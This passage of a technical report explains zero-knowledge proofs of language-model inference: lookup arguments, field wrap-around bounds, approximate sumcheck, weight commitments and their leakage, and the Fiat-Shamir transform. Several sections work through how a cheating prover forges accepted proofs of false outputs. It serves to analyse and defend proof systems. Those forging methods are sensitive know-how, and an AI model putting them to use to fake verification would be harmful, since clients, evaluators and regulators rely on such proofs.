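The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to −39, which is 58 modulo 97. The verifier picks the random number 6, where the polynomial equals 19. The prover claims that, at 6, the extension of the left denominators equals 9 and the extension of the right denominators equals 26, and the verifier checks that these values give 19. Another random number, 4, combines the two values into 9 + 4 × (26 − 9) = 77.

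The remaining claim is that the extension of the denominators is 77 at the point (6, 4). Each denominator is 20 − input − 10 × output, so the prover can split this into one claim about the input column and one about the output column. At the same point, the extension of the inputs is −27 and that of the outputs is −3, which gives 20 + 27 + 30 = 77. Both claims are evaluation claims like those left over from a matrix product.

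### Too many lookups for the field

LogUp fails if the number of lookups reaches the size of the prime. Modulo 97, a prover could use the false pair (1, 0) exactly 97 times. The fractions for that pair would add up to 97/(Z − 1), which is 0, so the equation would hold despite the false lookups. Drawing Z from a larger extension field does not help, since 97 copies of any number also add up to 0 there.

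In Solberg's field, this takes about 2.1 billion copies. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times the prime, so it could contain that many copies. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 726 chunks of at most 2<sup>30</sup>, each with its own column of counts. It then takes a random combination of the chunks so that a single GKR proof over the table covers all of them.

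### Wrap-around

Solberg's prime is 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 = 2,130,706,433. The product of two 8-bit numbers in his format is at most 127 × 127 = 16,129. A sum of 2<sup>15</sup> such products is at most 528,515,072, well below the prime, but a sum of 2<sup>18</sup> can reach 4,228,120,576, almost twice the prime. A true sum of 2,200,000,000 would be the same field element as 69,293,567. A prover could continue with the smaller number, and the sumcheck would still pass.

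Range checks have the same weakness. In the rounding example, the correct quotient of 9,201 and 4 was 2,300, but 532,678,909 also passes. Four times this number is 2,130,715,636, which is 9,203 plus the prime, so the remainder is 0 in the field, although over the integers it is about minus two billion. Solberg prevents this with another lookup, which shows that the quotient fits in 24 bits. This lookup also excludes the two other false quotients, one for each of the other wrong remainders.

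Solberg applies the same reasoning to every equation in the proof. If the difference between an equation's two sides is a multiple of the prime and smaller than the prime, it must be 0. So he adds up the maximum sizes of each equation's terms and shows that the total stays below the prime. For almost all equations, it is below 2<sup>30.9</sup>, about 2 billion. The bounds depend on each other, since the range check on one step's output limits the next step's input. Solberg also proves that each step has only one output that satisfies its equations and lookups. An assignment that satisfies all of them is therefore the true run of the integer model.

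Some operations had to change to stay within these bounds. In attention, each output sums values from all earlier tokens, up to about a million. The integer model sums them in blocks of 4,096 tokens, rounds each block's total, and then adds the rounded totals.

A missing bound is easy to overlook. In the normalization step, a row whose sum of squares is 130,050 should have the scaled value 32,512. But 130,050 × 2<sup>14</sup> is the prime plus 32,767, so it equals 32,767 modulo the prime, which is also an allowed table input. Without a bound on the sum, a prover could treat 130,050 as about 2, making the normalized row about 255 times too large. During development, Solberg's random searches found such false values for another rounding step, and he added the bound that excludes them. He proved the bounds by hand and tests the verifier with forged proofs, but has no machine-checked proof.

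A larger prime makes most of this unnecessary but slows the arithmetic. According to Solberg, zkGPT and zkLLM (an earlier prover for language models) use primes of about 255 bits, so one field element can hold any intermediate value. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field.

The bounds also make Solberg's integer model undefined on some inputs, for example when a value going into the SiLU table is too large. An honest prover then has to stop. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. Someone who knows the weights might still be able to construct one, and a server could use it as an excuse to refuse a request.

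### What exactness costs in accuracy

The integer model differs from the original, and Solberg measured by how much. On the WikiText-2 test set, he compared the tokens that each version ranks highest and each version's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next words a higher probability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

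| | Increase in perplexity | Same top token | MMLU (16-bit → integer) | GSM8K (16-bit → integer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the top token differs at 13.7% of positions, but the share of positions where it matches the real text falls only from 62.0% to 60.4%. Many changes therefore replace one wrong guess with another or happen where the model was close to a tie. Two ordinary 8-bit versions of the same model raised perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%, so 8-bit matrix products alone do not explain the loss.

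Solberg looked for the cause of the perplexity gap by making one step at a time more precise. The table-based softmax added nothing measurable to the gap. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, the two matrices that attention multiplies to get its scores, removed 37% of it. But the scores would then no longer fit the exponential table, and he estimates that the extra steps would make proving take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384. For the Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap without making the proof larger.

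Benchmark scores can also change for reasons other than lost precision. On GSM8K, 527 of the integer Qwen3-32B's 1,319 answers began in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit model. Both versions were right less often when they answered in that style, and Solberg attributes most of the integer model's drop in GSM8K score to the change in style.

FlashProve also proves an integer model, based on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. According to Solberg, the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 text and 9.4% on another, and Anthropic ran no task benchmarks. FlashProve and Solberg used different models and test texts, so these figures are not evidence that FlashProve's conversion is better than Solberg's.

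Even a small difference per token matters over a whole reply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that a reply generated with floating-point arithmetic or random sampling could differ from what FlashProve's proof covers. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, this happened in all 192 stored replies that Anthropic's researchers checked. The replies came from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer model's top token at every position. The researchers only scored the replies and did not run the full cryptographic check. The result is not surprising, because if each token differed independently with a probability of 6.8%, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. A provider that wants to prove its replies by exact match therefore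 has to serve the integer model itself.

### A sumcheck for approximate results

Bitan and colleagues object to the whole approach because it proves the exact execution of a computation that only approximates the intended one. They instead change the sumcheck protocol to work directly on real or complex numbers. The prover claims that a sum is approximately H. In each round, the verifier accepts if the two values of the prover's polynomial add up to the running claim within a tolerance δ. Both parties can use ordinary approximate arithmetic, as long as their errors are small enough for that tolerance.

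Soundness then has a different meaning. An exact sumcheck rejects any false claim with high probability, while the approximate version rejects only claims with a large enough error. If the claimed sum is off by Δ, the probability that the verifier accepts is at most roughly

v × d / |S| + 2<sup>v</sup> × ((v + 1) × δ / Δ)<sup>1/c</sup>.

v is the number of rounds, d is the degree, and |S| is the number of possible challenges. The exponent c is about 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex numbers. The first term is the error of the ordinary sumcheck, and the second is small only if Δ is far larger than δ.

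The reason is an attack that is impossible in a field. With exact arithmetic, a false claim stays false unless it becomes exactly true in some round, but with approximate arithmetic, a prover can shrink its error a little in every round. In the four-input neuron from earlier, the true total was 25 and the honest first message was 7 + 16X − 5X². A prover that claims 26 can add 2(X − ½)² to this message. The extra term is ½ at both 0 and 1, so the values add up to 26. If the verifier picks the challenge 0.3, the error falls from 1 to 0.08. Any challenge between 0 and 1 leaves an error of at most ½.

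Repeating the trick at least halves the error in every round. Over the 13 rounds needed for a neuron with 5,120 inputs, the error shrinks at least 8,192-fold, and in about half of all runs it shrinks more than 10<sup>14</sup>-fold. Numbers in 64-bit floating point have about 16 significant digits, so even if the verifier set its tolerance near that limit, a claim wrong by several percent could pass about half the time. The bound of Bitan and colleagues is weaker still. For this neuron, it guarantees rejection with probability one half only if Δ is about 10<sup>26</sup> times δ for real numbers, or 10<sup>18</sup> times for complex numbers. The messages would therefore need far more digits than the model's 16-bit numbers have.

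The gradual attack becomes more dangerous when a hash function supplies the challenges, because the prover can then retry each round in private. Bitan and colleagues find that if the whole protocol has error ε over r rounds, a single round has an error of about ε<sup>3/r</sup> for real numbers and ε<sup>2/r</sup> for complex numbers, and they give an attack that nearly reaches this bound. With 13 rounds and a total error of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the error per round is about 2<sup>−23</sup> for real numbers and 2<sup>−15</sup> for complex numbers, so a cheating prover would need roughly 8 million tries per round in the real case and only tens of thousands in the complex case.

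Bitan and colleagues apply their protocol to inner products of vectors split among several parties, and leave its use inside GKR to future work. A proof for a private model would also need commitments that can be used to check claims about real-valued weights, and a way to handle steps such as softmax.

Other work accepts the floating-point computation and checks that its errors are plausible. *TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante) records 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. A verifier with the model can use them to check the computation, even on a different GPU or with a different order of addition. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) calculates for each operation how far an honest 16-bit result can be from a more precise reference. In tests with 12 prompts each on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, honest runs stayed within these limits, though the largest errors in operations such as dot products and attention reached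 69 to 83% of the limit. The tests covered only honest runs, so they don't show how much a dishonest provider could change without exceeding the limits.

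## Committing to the weights and keeping them hidden

The proof for the two-layer network left the verifier with two claims to check: that the extension of U is 19 at (6, 4) and that the extension of B is 18 at (4, 5). Both tables contain weights, which the verifier does not have, so the prover has to supply the two values and prove that they are correct.

An ordinary hash of the weight file would fix the weights, but the prover could then prove a value only by revealing the whole file. A polynomial commitment lets the prover prove one value at a time. It has three operations:

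1. Commit: the prover turns the table into a short string and publishes it.
2. Open: for a given point, the prover states the value of the table's extension and produces a proof of it.
3. Check: the verifier accepts or rejects, using only the string, the point, the value and the proof.

The scheme is binding if no realistic prover can open the same string to two different values at the same point. The provider publishes the string when it releases the model, and the random points come later, in response to a prompt, so the weights have already determined the values at those points. In the dishonest run of the neuron example, the prover needed a weight value of 89, but the commitment would have allowed only 48.

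The same scheme covers the rounded quotients and other values that the lookups use, which the prover commits to anew in every proof.

### Commitments from pairings

Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published the best-known pairing-based scheme in 2010. It relies on dividing polynomials. Written as coefficients, the weights (2, 1, 3, 4) give f(X) = 2 + X + 3X² + 4X³, whose value at 3 is 140. The polynomial f(X) − 140 is therefore zero at 3, and X − 3 divides it exactly:

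f(X) − 140 = (X − 3)(4X² + 15X + 46).

For any value other than 140, the division would leave a remainder. The verifier tests the equation at a single secret point s. Suppose s is 10. Modulo 97, the commitment is f(10) = 44, the claimed value 140 becomes 43, and the proof is the quotient's value at 10, which is 14. The two sides are 44 − 43 = 1 and (10 − 3) × 14 = 98, which is also 1 modulo 97.

A prover that knew s could cheat. To claim a value of 50, it would solve 44 − 50 = 7 × proof and send 13 as the proof. The scheme therefore hides s in points on an elliptic curve. A setup publishes the points for 1, s, s² and so on. Anyone can compute commitments and proofs by adding these points and multiplying them by known numbers, but nobody can feasibly recover s from them. The verifier checks the multiplication in the equation with a pairing, an operation on two curve points. Cryptographers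 call the setup trusted because whoever runs it must destroy s. If many people each contribute a share of s, it stays secret as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

The multilinear version needs one quotient per variable. The roughly 33 billion weights of Qwen2.5-32B fit in a table of 2<sup>35</sup> entries, so an opening would take 35 curve points of 48 bytes each, less than 2 KB. But the setup would have to publish a point for every entry, about 1.6 TB, which is a reason to split the weights into smaller tables. The curve must also be large to keep s hidden, and the proof's arithmetic must be modulo the size of the curve's group, a prime of about 255 bits.

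Some systems get short proofs without a trusted setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports proofs whose size does not depend on the model's depth. It uses recursion, in which one proof shows that other proofs are valid.

### Commitments from hashes

Hash-based schemes have no secret to destroy. Solberg first stretches the table with a Reed-Solomon code, which evaluates the polynomial f at twice as many points as it has coefficients. Modulo 97, the powers of 33 repeat after eight steps, and the code evaluates f at those eight points:

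| Point | 1 | 33 | 22 | 47 | −1 | −33 | −22 | −47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 95 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 41 | 65 | 48 |

Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so changing any weight changes at least five of the eight numbers. The prover then builds a Merkle tree by hashing each number and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. The root is the commitment. To reveal a number, the prover sends it with the few hashes needed to recompute the root. The prover could substitute a different number only by finding a hash collision.

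To open the commitment, the prover repeatedly halves the list. The points come in pairs x and −x, and a challenge r combines the two numbers a and b of each pair into one:

new number = (a + b)/2 + r × ((a − b)/(2x) − (a + b)/2).

With r = 7, the eight numbers become 5, 21, 82 and 66. These encode the half-length weight table (−5, 10), the same table that sumcheck would produce by setting the second variable to 7. With r = 10, the four numbers become two, both equal to 48, which is the value of the weights' extension at (10, 7).

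The prover commits to each halved list, and the verifier picks random positions and checks that the numbers there follow from the previous list, without reading the whole lists. To end with 89 instead of 48, the prover could change two of the four numbers in the second list, but a random check would catch the change half the time. A prover that knew the challenges in advance could tailor its lists to them. BaseFold, the method Solberg uses, therefore draws new challenges for the halving and runs a sumcheck alongside it to turn the claim at (10, 7) into a claim at the point formed by the new challenges.

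By Solberg's analysis, a cheating prover passes one check with probability up to about 72%, and all 153 checks with probability about 2<sup>−73</sup>. Requiring extra computation for each private retry brings the figure to 2<sup>−103</sup>. He knows of no published theorem that covers his exact combination of techniques, so he builds the argument from established results. He says this is the only step of his soundness analysis that does not directly apply a stated theorem.

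The code and the hashes work with small numbers, so Solberg and FlashProve can use small primes, but the proofs are large. Each of the 153 checks reveals four numbers from every column of data, and a column holds at most 2<sup>23</sup> values. The weights of Qwen2.5-32B fill at least 3,900 columns, which adds nearly 10 MB to every proof. Solberg allows up to 15% zero padding in the weight tables so that the columns are longer and fewer are needed.

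| | Pairing-based | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|
| Field | about 255 bits | 31 or 64 bits in the systems above |
| Setup | a secret that someone must destroy | none |
| Opening proof | kilobytes | megabytes |
| Security rests on | elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break | a hash function |

### Many claims, one opening

Opening every claim separately would take a lot of computation, so provers combine the claims. For the two-layer network, a sumcheck like the one that merged two claims about A can move the claims about U and B to one common point. At (2, 3), for example, the extension of U is 5 and the extension of B is 12. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 4, which leaves the single claim that the extension of U + 4B at (2, 3) is 5 + 4 × 12 = 53.

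The prover never committed to U + 4B, but the code of a sum is the sum of the codes, so the verifier can compute any number in the combined list from the numbers revealed for U and B. A single round of halving therefore covers both tables. The same method works for all the columns in a large proof. Solberg combines the claims of each layer while that layer's data is still in memory, so the prover no longer has to rebuild every layer's data twice more. This change cut proving time by 8 to 13%.

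The prover encodes and hashes the weights only once per model. For the 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5 MB commitment that, as Help Net Security reports, covers roughly 16 million requests. Spread over those requests, the 39 minutes adds less than a fifth of a millisecond to each, compared with about nine seconds to prove a request of 1,024 tokens. But every proof must open the weights, and each opening can reveal something about them.

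### Masking the sumcheck

In the neuron example, the client recovered all four weights from a single run because each of the prover's messages is a function of the weights. Random masks prevent this. In the version that Sanjaya and colleagues describe, the prover multiplies a random polynomial by a challenge and adds the result to the polynomial it is summing.

For the neuron, the prover could draw the mask

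R(X₁, X₂) = 5 + 3X₁ + 8X₁² + 20X₂ + 6X₂²,

whose values at the four 0/1 points add up to 94. The protocol then goes as follows:

1. The prover commits to R and sends its sum, 94.
2. The verifier picks a random ρ, say 2. The claim becomes 25 + 2 × 94 = 213, or 19 modulo 97.
3. The two run sumcheck on g + 2R. The first message is 79 + 28X + 27X² instead of 7 + 16X − 5X².
4. After the challenges 10 and 7, the running claim is 53. The prover opens R at (10, 7), where its value is 8, and the verifier checks that 37 + 2 × 8 = 53.

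In the unmasked run, the client learned from the first message that w₁ + 5w₂ = 7. With the mask, it sees only 79, which is 7 plus twice a random number. The mask does not help a cheating prover, because the prover commits to R before it sees ρ. If the prover claims 26 for the neuron, a false sum for R can cancel the error for at most one value of ρ.

*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* multiplies F, rather than the mask R, by ρ and runs sumcheck on ρF + R, so the mask stays in place even if ρ is 0. The prover also hides R by committing to a random polynomial Z with extra variables. Summing Z over those variables gives R. At the end, the prover states one value of R and uses another sumcheck to prove that it came from Z.

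The final check still reveals that the extension of the weights equals 48 at (10, 7), which gives the verifier one more equation about the weights. A common remedy is to add a random multiple of X₁(1 − X₁) to the extension. This term is zero at all 0/1 points, so the sum is unchanged. For example, adding 9X₁(1 − X₁) changes the revealed value from 48 to 14. The prover needs a fresh random multiple for each proof and has to commit to it as well.

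Small errors in such constructions are easy to miss. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a machine-checked proof exposed an error in about 30 pages of mathematics. The company had claimed that a protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that it leaks nothing, but it was only statistically zero-knowledge, which allows a negligible leak. Even that guarantee held only against a verifier that follows the rules.

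### Commitments that wear out

Even with a masked sumcheck, the openings would leak the weights. Any four of the eight encoded numbers above determine the four weights, and every opening reveals a few of them. Solberg's proofs have no masks and always use the same encoding of the weights. Each proof reveals 153 random groups of four numbers from each column, out of 2<sup>22</sup> groups. After T proofs, someone who collects them has a fraction

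1 − e<sup>−153T / 2<sup>22</sup></sup>

of each column, and half of a column is enough to compute all of its weights. Solberg puts the limit at about 19,000 proofs. At his speed of 92.5 seconds per 4,096-token proof, a single GPU would give away the whole model in about 20 days. The proofs also reveal values from inside the computation, so he warns against proving different clients' requests together, which would leak their prompts to each other.

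A hiding commitment mixes random numbers into the encoding. Suppose the prover hides a single weight, 2, in the line 2 + 9X, where the slope 9 is random. Revealing the line's value at 5, which is 47, leaks nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has exactly one slope that gives 47. Revealing a second point determines the line, and therefore the weight. With more random coefficients, the prover can safely reveal more values, but still only a limited number.

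FlashProve's commitment is hiding and has such a limit. According to Solberg, it can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. At FlashProve's speed, a single GPU would need almost five years to reach the limit with 1,024-token requests, but 1,000 GPUs sharing one commitment would take less than two days. The provider then has to spend another 39 minutes committing to the weights with new randomness.

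*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher, avoids the limit by opening the encoded weights inside the zero-knowledge proof. The verifier gets a proof that the opened values match the commitment without seeing them, so one commitment can serve any number of proofs.

### What a client can still see

Schemes that hide the weights usually leave the architecture public, because the verifier needs to know which layers it is checking. FlashProve does this, as Infobae notes. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) try to hide the architecture too, by committing to the whole network and treating it as a graph of standard matrix operations.

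Model sizes are harder to hide, since a larger model takes longer to prove and usually gives a larger proof. A provider can pad its proofs to a fixed upper limit, but then it has to prove the padding too. *FlashProve-Next* makes only upper limits on sizes public, although its settings still reveal the rough dimensions of models without a mixture of experts. It leaves hiding the differences between architectures to later work. It also commits to the system prompt, so a provider can prove it used that prompt without showing it to the client.

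Proving time can reveal more about a model than its size. Anthropic warns that someone who measures how long FlashProve takes could learn something about the weights, and according to Infobae, it did not address this problem in the current version. For example, a prover that skipped zeros would finish sooner on some weights than on others.

A missing proof can also leak information. If the weights of Solberg's integer model were secret, a client whose prompt made an honest prover stop would learn that a sum of products had exceeded a known limit, and could vary the prompt to learn more. *FlashProve-Next* argues that any nonzero rate of such numerical failures lets an observer distinguish hidden computations after enough requests. The paper sets a tolerance for rounding errors that is meant to accept every honest run, and requires that the remaining failures, such as outages, not depend on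 secrets.

### Who publishes the commitment

Clients also need to get the right commitment. Solberg has a registry publish it when the model is released, together with a hash of everything outside the weights that affects the result, such as scales and lookup tables. The server must not supply either one, since a server that picks the tables can change the model without altering the weights. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and the hash, so nobody has to trust the registry.

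For a closed model, only the provider can compute the commitment, and the client doesn't trust the provider. A provider could commit to weights too large for the bounds that prevent wrap-around, and a proof with those weights would guarantee nothing. Solberg suggests that the provider prove once per release that all weights are in range. This would take about 33 billion lookups, less than 5% of the lookups in one 16,384-token proof, but he has not built the range proof.

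A provider could also show evaluators one commitment and customers another. Each proof would be valid, but the evaluators would have tested a model that customers never use. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* describes a system in which laboratories would publish a fingerprint of every model they release, though neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to adopt it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which discusses possible agreements between governments, suggests that developers commit all versions of a model, including those saved during training, to at least one independent governing body.

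The web uses public logs to deal with a similar problem with the certificates that identify websites. A log is a growing list whose operator signs its Merkle root. An operator that shows different lists to different people has to sign conflicting roots, and anyone who holds both roots can prove that it did so. A log of model commitments would let a customer check that its commitment string is the one the evaluators used.

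This is harder with commitments that can be used only a limited number of times. When a provider replaces one, the new string looks unrelated to the old one, even if the weights are the same. The provider would have to prove that both contain the same weights, for example by showing that the two extensions agree at a random point, without revealing the values. Otherwise, a client cannot tell whether an evaluation of the old commitment still applies.

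## Replacing the live verifier with a hash function

The proofs so far need a live verifier to pick random challenges. A record of the exchange is weak evidence to anyone else, such as a regulator, who cannot tell a random challenge from one the two parties agreed on. Suppose the prover claims that the four-input neuron outputs 26, when the true output is 25. As in the earlier dishonest run, its first message is 7 + 17X − 5X². A verifier colluding with the prover picks the challenge 0, the only value at which this polynomial agrees with the true one. The prover can then be honest for the rest of the proof. Its second message is 2 + 7X − 4X², which at the challenge 7 gives −145. This equals W(0, 7) × V(0, 7) = −5 × 29, so every check in the record passes.

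Zero knowledge means that a simulator can write convincing transcripts without the weights. Anyone can run the simulator, so a transcript alone proves nothing. The live verifier has better evidence only because it knows it chose each challenge after seeing the prover's message.

### Hashing the conversation

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to do without the verifier's coin tosses, originally to turn an identification scheme into a digital signature. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the conversation so far. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string that looks random, and changing any part of the data gives an unrelated string. Whoever receives the finished proof can recompute the hashes and make the usual checks, even years later.

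For the neuron, the prover sends two numbers per round, the polynomial's value at 1 and its leading coefficient. The transcript then grows as follows, if the hashes happen to give the same challenges as before:

| Step | Added to the transcript | Hash of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | protocol name, weight commitment, inputs (1, 5, 2, 3), output 25 | |
| Round 1 | 18, −5 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 20, −9 | 7 |
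| End | weight value 48 and its opening proof | |

A prover that claims 26 changes the input to the first hash, so it gets an unrelated first challenge. It can no longer arrange for the challenge to be 0 and can only try different messages until one happens to produce a favorable challenge.

The hash input must start with the statement being proved, including the claimed output. Suppose a protocol hashes only the prover's messages. The verifier works out each polynomial's value at 0 by subtraction from the running claim, so the claimed output affects the checks but not the challenges. The prover can therefore choose arbitrary messages and then solve for a claimed output that passes. For example, it might send 40 and 0 in the first round and 3 and 1 in the second. If the hashes again give 10 and 7, the last running claim has to be 37, and only a claimed output of 1 produces that value. The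 verifier then accepts 1, although the neuron's output is 25.

The prover cannot choose the false output in this attack, because the arithmetic determines it. This restriction gives little protection. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov point out in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild* that a forger needs only one public number with some freedom to vary, such as a random nonce, to make up the difference, and can then set the other public numbers as it likes.

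Cryptographers call the careless version the weak Fiat-Shamir transform and the version that hashes the whole statement the strong one. The statement for a language model is long. Solberg's transcript starts with the statement described at the start of this report and the published hash of the scales and lookup tables. *VRMaaS* (2026) is a prototype for proving the scores of reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. It also hashes identifiers for the request, the verifier and the service configuration. A prover therefore cannot reuse a challenge for another request or another version of a lookup table.

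The prover must also fix everything a challenge tests before it computes that challenge. In the lookup argument, for example, it must commit to the looked-up pairs and the counts before it hashes to get Z. Sanjaya and colleagues note that this forces the prover to work through the layers in order, because each layer's challenges depend on the messages for all the layers before it in the proof. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens draws about 510,000 challenges.

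### What the security proof assumes

The usual security argument for the transform treats the hash as a random function that everyone, including a cheating prover, can query. In this random-oracle model, each new input gets a fresh random answer and a repeated input gets the same answer as before, so a challenge is as unpredictable as one from a live verifier.

A real hash function is a short public program, not a random function. A theorem in the random-oracle model therefore rules out attacks that would work with any hash, but not attacks that exploit how the actual hash computes its answers. Solberg proves his theorem in this model. He uses BLAKE3 in a nonstandard sequential mode of his own, which saves time on each challenge. He argues that the mode behaves like a random function as long as BLAKE3's core does.

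Even a perfect hash lets the prover retry in private. In the toy field of 97 elements, a false first message escapes detection with probability 2/97, so a cheating prover needs about 49 attempts on average. With challenges from Solberg's 31-bit base field, it would need about a billion, which a GPU can compute in seconds. Computing Q hashes can multiply the prover's chance of success by up to Q, so the soundness error must still be acceptably small after multiplying by Q.

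### Round-by-round soundness

A small total error isn't enough either. Consider a protocol in which the verifier asks 128 yes-or-no questions in sequence, and a cheating prover can answer each with probability ½. A live verifier accepts a false claim with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>. With a hash, the prover can retry each question it fails by changing its message there, while keeping its earlier successes. This takes about two attempts per question, or about 256 hashes in total. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the ways the transform makes a sound protocol unsound. Deriving all 128 questions from a single hash avoids this attack, because the prover must then succeed on all of them at once.

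Requiring round-by-round soundness excludes such cases. Under this definition, every partial conversation is labeled doomed or not doomed. A conversation about a false statement starts out doomed, and the verifier rejects any conversation that ends doomed. The protocol has round-by-round error ε if each challenge has probability at most ε of turning a doomed conversation into one that is not doomed. A prover that computes Q hashes then has probability at most about Q × ε of proving a false statement.

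In Solberg's analysis, a conversation is doomed when it contains a false claim about the committed data. Sumcheck fits this definition well because each round has its own error bound.

Three of the challenges in Sable that a cheating prover could retry compare as follows:

| Challenge | Chance of rescue per attempt | Hashes per attempt | Chance per hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sumcheck or GKR round | 2<sup>−119.7</sup> | 1 | 2<sup>−119.7</sup> |
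| Random numbers for the lookups | 2<sup>−92.9</sup> | 2<sup>11</sup> | 2<sup>−103.9</sup> |
| Positions to check in the commitment | 2<sup>−73.4</sup> | 2<sup>30</sup> | 2<sup>−103.4</sup> |

The third column comes from a proof of work. Before the transcript yields the 153 positions, the prover has to find a number whose hash with the transcript has 30 prescribed bits. This takes about a billion attempts. An honest prover does it once per proof, but a cheating prover has to do it again for every set of positions it wants to try.

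Solberg's figure of 2<sup>−103</sup> is therefore the chance of success per hash. A prover that makes one attempt at the positions succeeds with probability up to 2<sup>−73.4</sup>. A prover that computes 2<sup>80</sup> hashes succeeds with probability at most about 1 in 11 million. A billion machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, would take about 400,000 years to compute 2<sup>103.4</sup> hashes.

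The errors of all rounds add up with a live verifier, as they did for the layers of a network, but not with a hash function, because each hash is an attempt at only one of the 510,000 challenges. The weakest challenge therefore determines the error, and a longer proof doesn't change it.

### Computations built to deceive

Cryptographers have known for decades of protocols that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real hash function. Those protocols were designed to fail, so practitioners mostly ignored them. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found the same failure in a protocol that people use, which combines GKR with a polynomial commitment to the private values, much like the systems in this report. They show that, for every choice of hash function and commitment scheme, there is a circuit for which a prover can produce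 an accepted proof of a false statement.

The attack requires a proof system that accepts circuits deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment. The cheating prover must know the exact hash and commitment scheme, including any random parameters, and be able to choose the circuit. Khovratovich and colleagues also give versions for a circuit fixed in advance, but those need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions. The attack works even against the strong transform, which hashes the whole statement. The interactive protocol remains sound for every circuit, so the weakness comes entirely from replacing the verifier with a hash.

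A second theorem shows that proving only sensible computations does not make a user safe. Given almost any circuit, an input and a desired output, an attacker can write another circuit that computes exactly the same function, together with an accepted proof that the input gives the desired output, even if it does not. An evaluator could test the altered model on any number of prompts and find nothing wrong, because the attack changes only how the circuit is written.

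This matters for inference because the provider often chooses the model. If the provider also supplies the circuit, a client who trusts the proof is trusting a circuit the provider wrote. Hidden flaws in a large circuit are hard to find, and if the provider keeps its architecture secret, the client cannot inspect the circuit at all. A safer design lets the provider choose only sizes and weights, and has the verifier build the circuit from standard layer types.

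No one has publicly reported a forged proof for an ordinary circuit in a deployed system. Khovratovich and colleagues think their attack does not apply to very simple circuits with only one natural form, such as the fraction trees used in lookup arguments. They do not mention the sumcheck for a matrix product, but it is about as rigid, so the same reasoning probably applies. Recursion is a greater concern, because a circuit that checks another proof has to compute the verifier's hash, which is one of the things the attack needs. Solberg plans to use recursion to shrink his proofs and has already built a circuit for BLAKE3. A security proof in the random-oracle model cannot cover this case directly, because a truly random function has no program that a circuit could compute.

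The conditions suggest limiting circuits to less depth than the hash requires, or using a hash that takes more depth to compute. A system can also choose the hash's random parameters after the circuit is final, which blocks the basic attack but not the versions with a fixed circuit. Polyhedra, which develops the GKR prover Expander, added mitigations after Khovratovich and colleagues warned it about the attack.

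*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond GKR to systems in which a program generates the equations to prove, as a compiler does. If the first challenge depends on the program instead of the equations, and the conversion from program to equations is expressive enough, someone who controls the program can break soundness. Affected systems include variants of Spartan, a proof system that Jolt uses as a component. Deriving the first challenge from the generated equations fixes this. Fenzi proves that the system is then as sound as one given the equations directly.

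Fenzi's fix requires hashing a much larger object, although a verifier could do this once per model. Solberg's transcript absorbs a description of the circuit instead of the full list of equations, which resembles the case Fenzi warns about. But his verifier derives the layout itself from a few sizes and constants, and a provider cannot encode an arbitrary program in those. The attack therefore seems unlikely there, though no one has proved this.

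### Errors in working code

Provers have lost far more security to ordinary programming mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

- The hash leaves out part of the public statement.
- The hash leaves out some of the prover's earlier messages.
- Two different lists of data look the same once the program has joined them for hashing. The lists 1, 23 and 12, 3 both become "123" if nothing marks the boundary.
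- The protocol's error is acceptable with a live verifier but too large once the prover can retry.
- The prover can win one round at a time, as with the 128 questions.

All five errors let a cheating prover forge proofs, but honest proofs still pass, so testing with honest proofs never finds them and they can last for years. SnarkJS, a library for SNARKs, left earlier messages out of its hashes from May 2021 to May 2023. Nearly 5,400 GitHub projects used the library, and it is unknown whether anyone lost money through the flaw. Implementations of Spartan and several other proof systems, as well as electronic voting protocols, have hashed incomplete statements.

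Some of these mistakes began as attempts to save time. Designers of several libraries for shared digital signatures replaced many repetitions of a yes-or-no test with one run that drew its challenge from a huge set. They expected a larger set to make the error smaller, but for some false statements it stayed at ½. Proving a neural network's computation creates the same temptation, because the prover hashes a lot of data and runs faster if it leaves some out.

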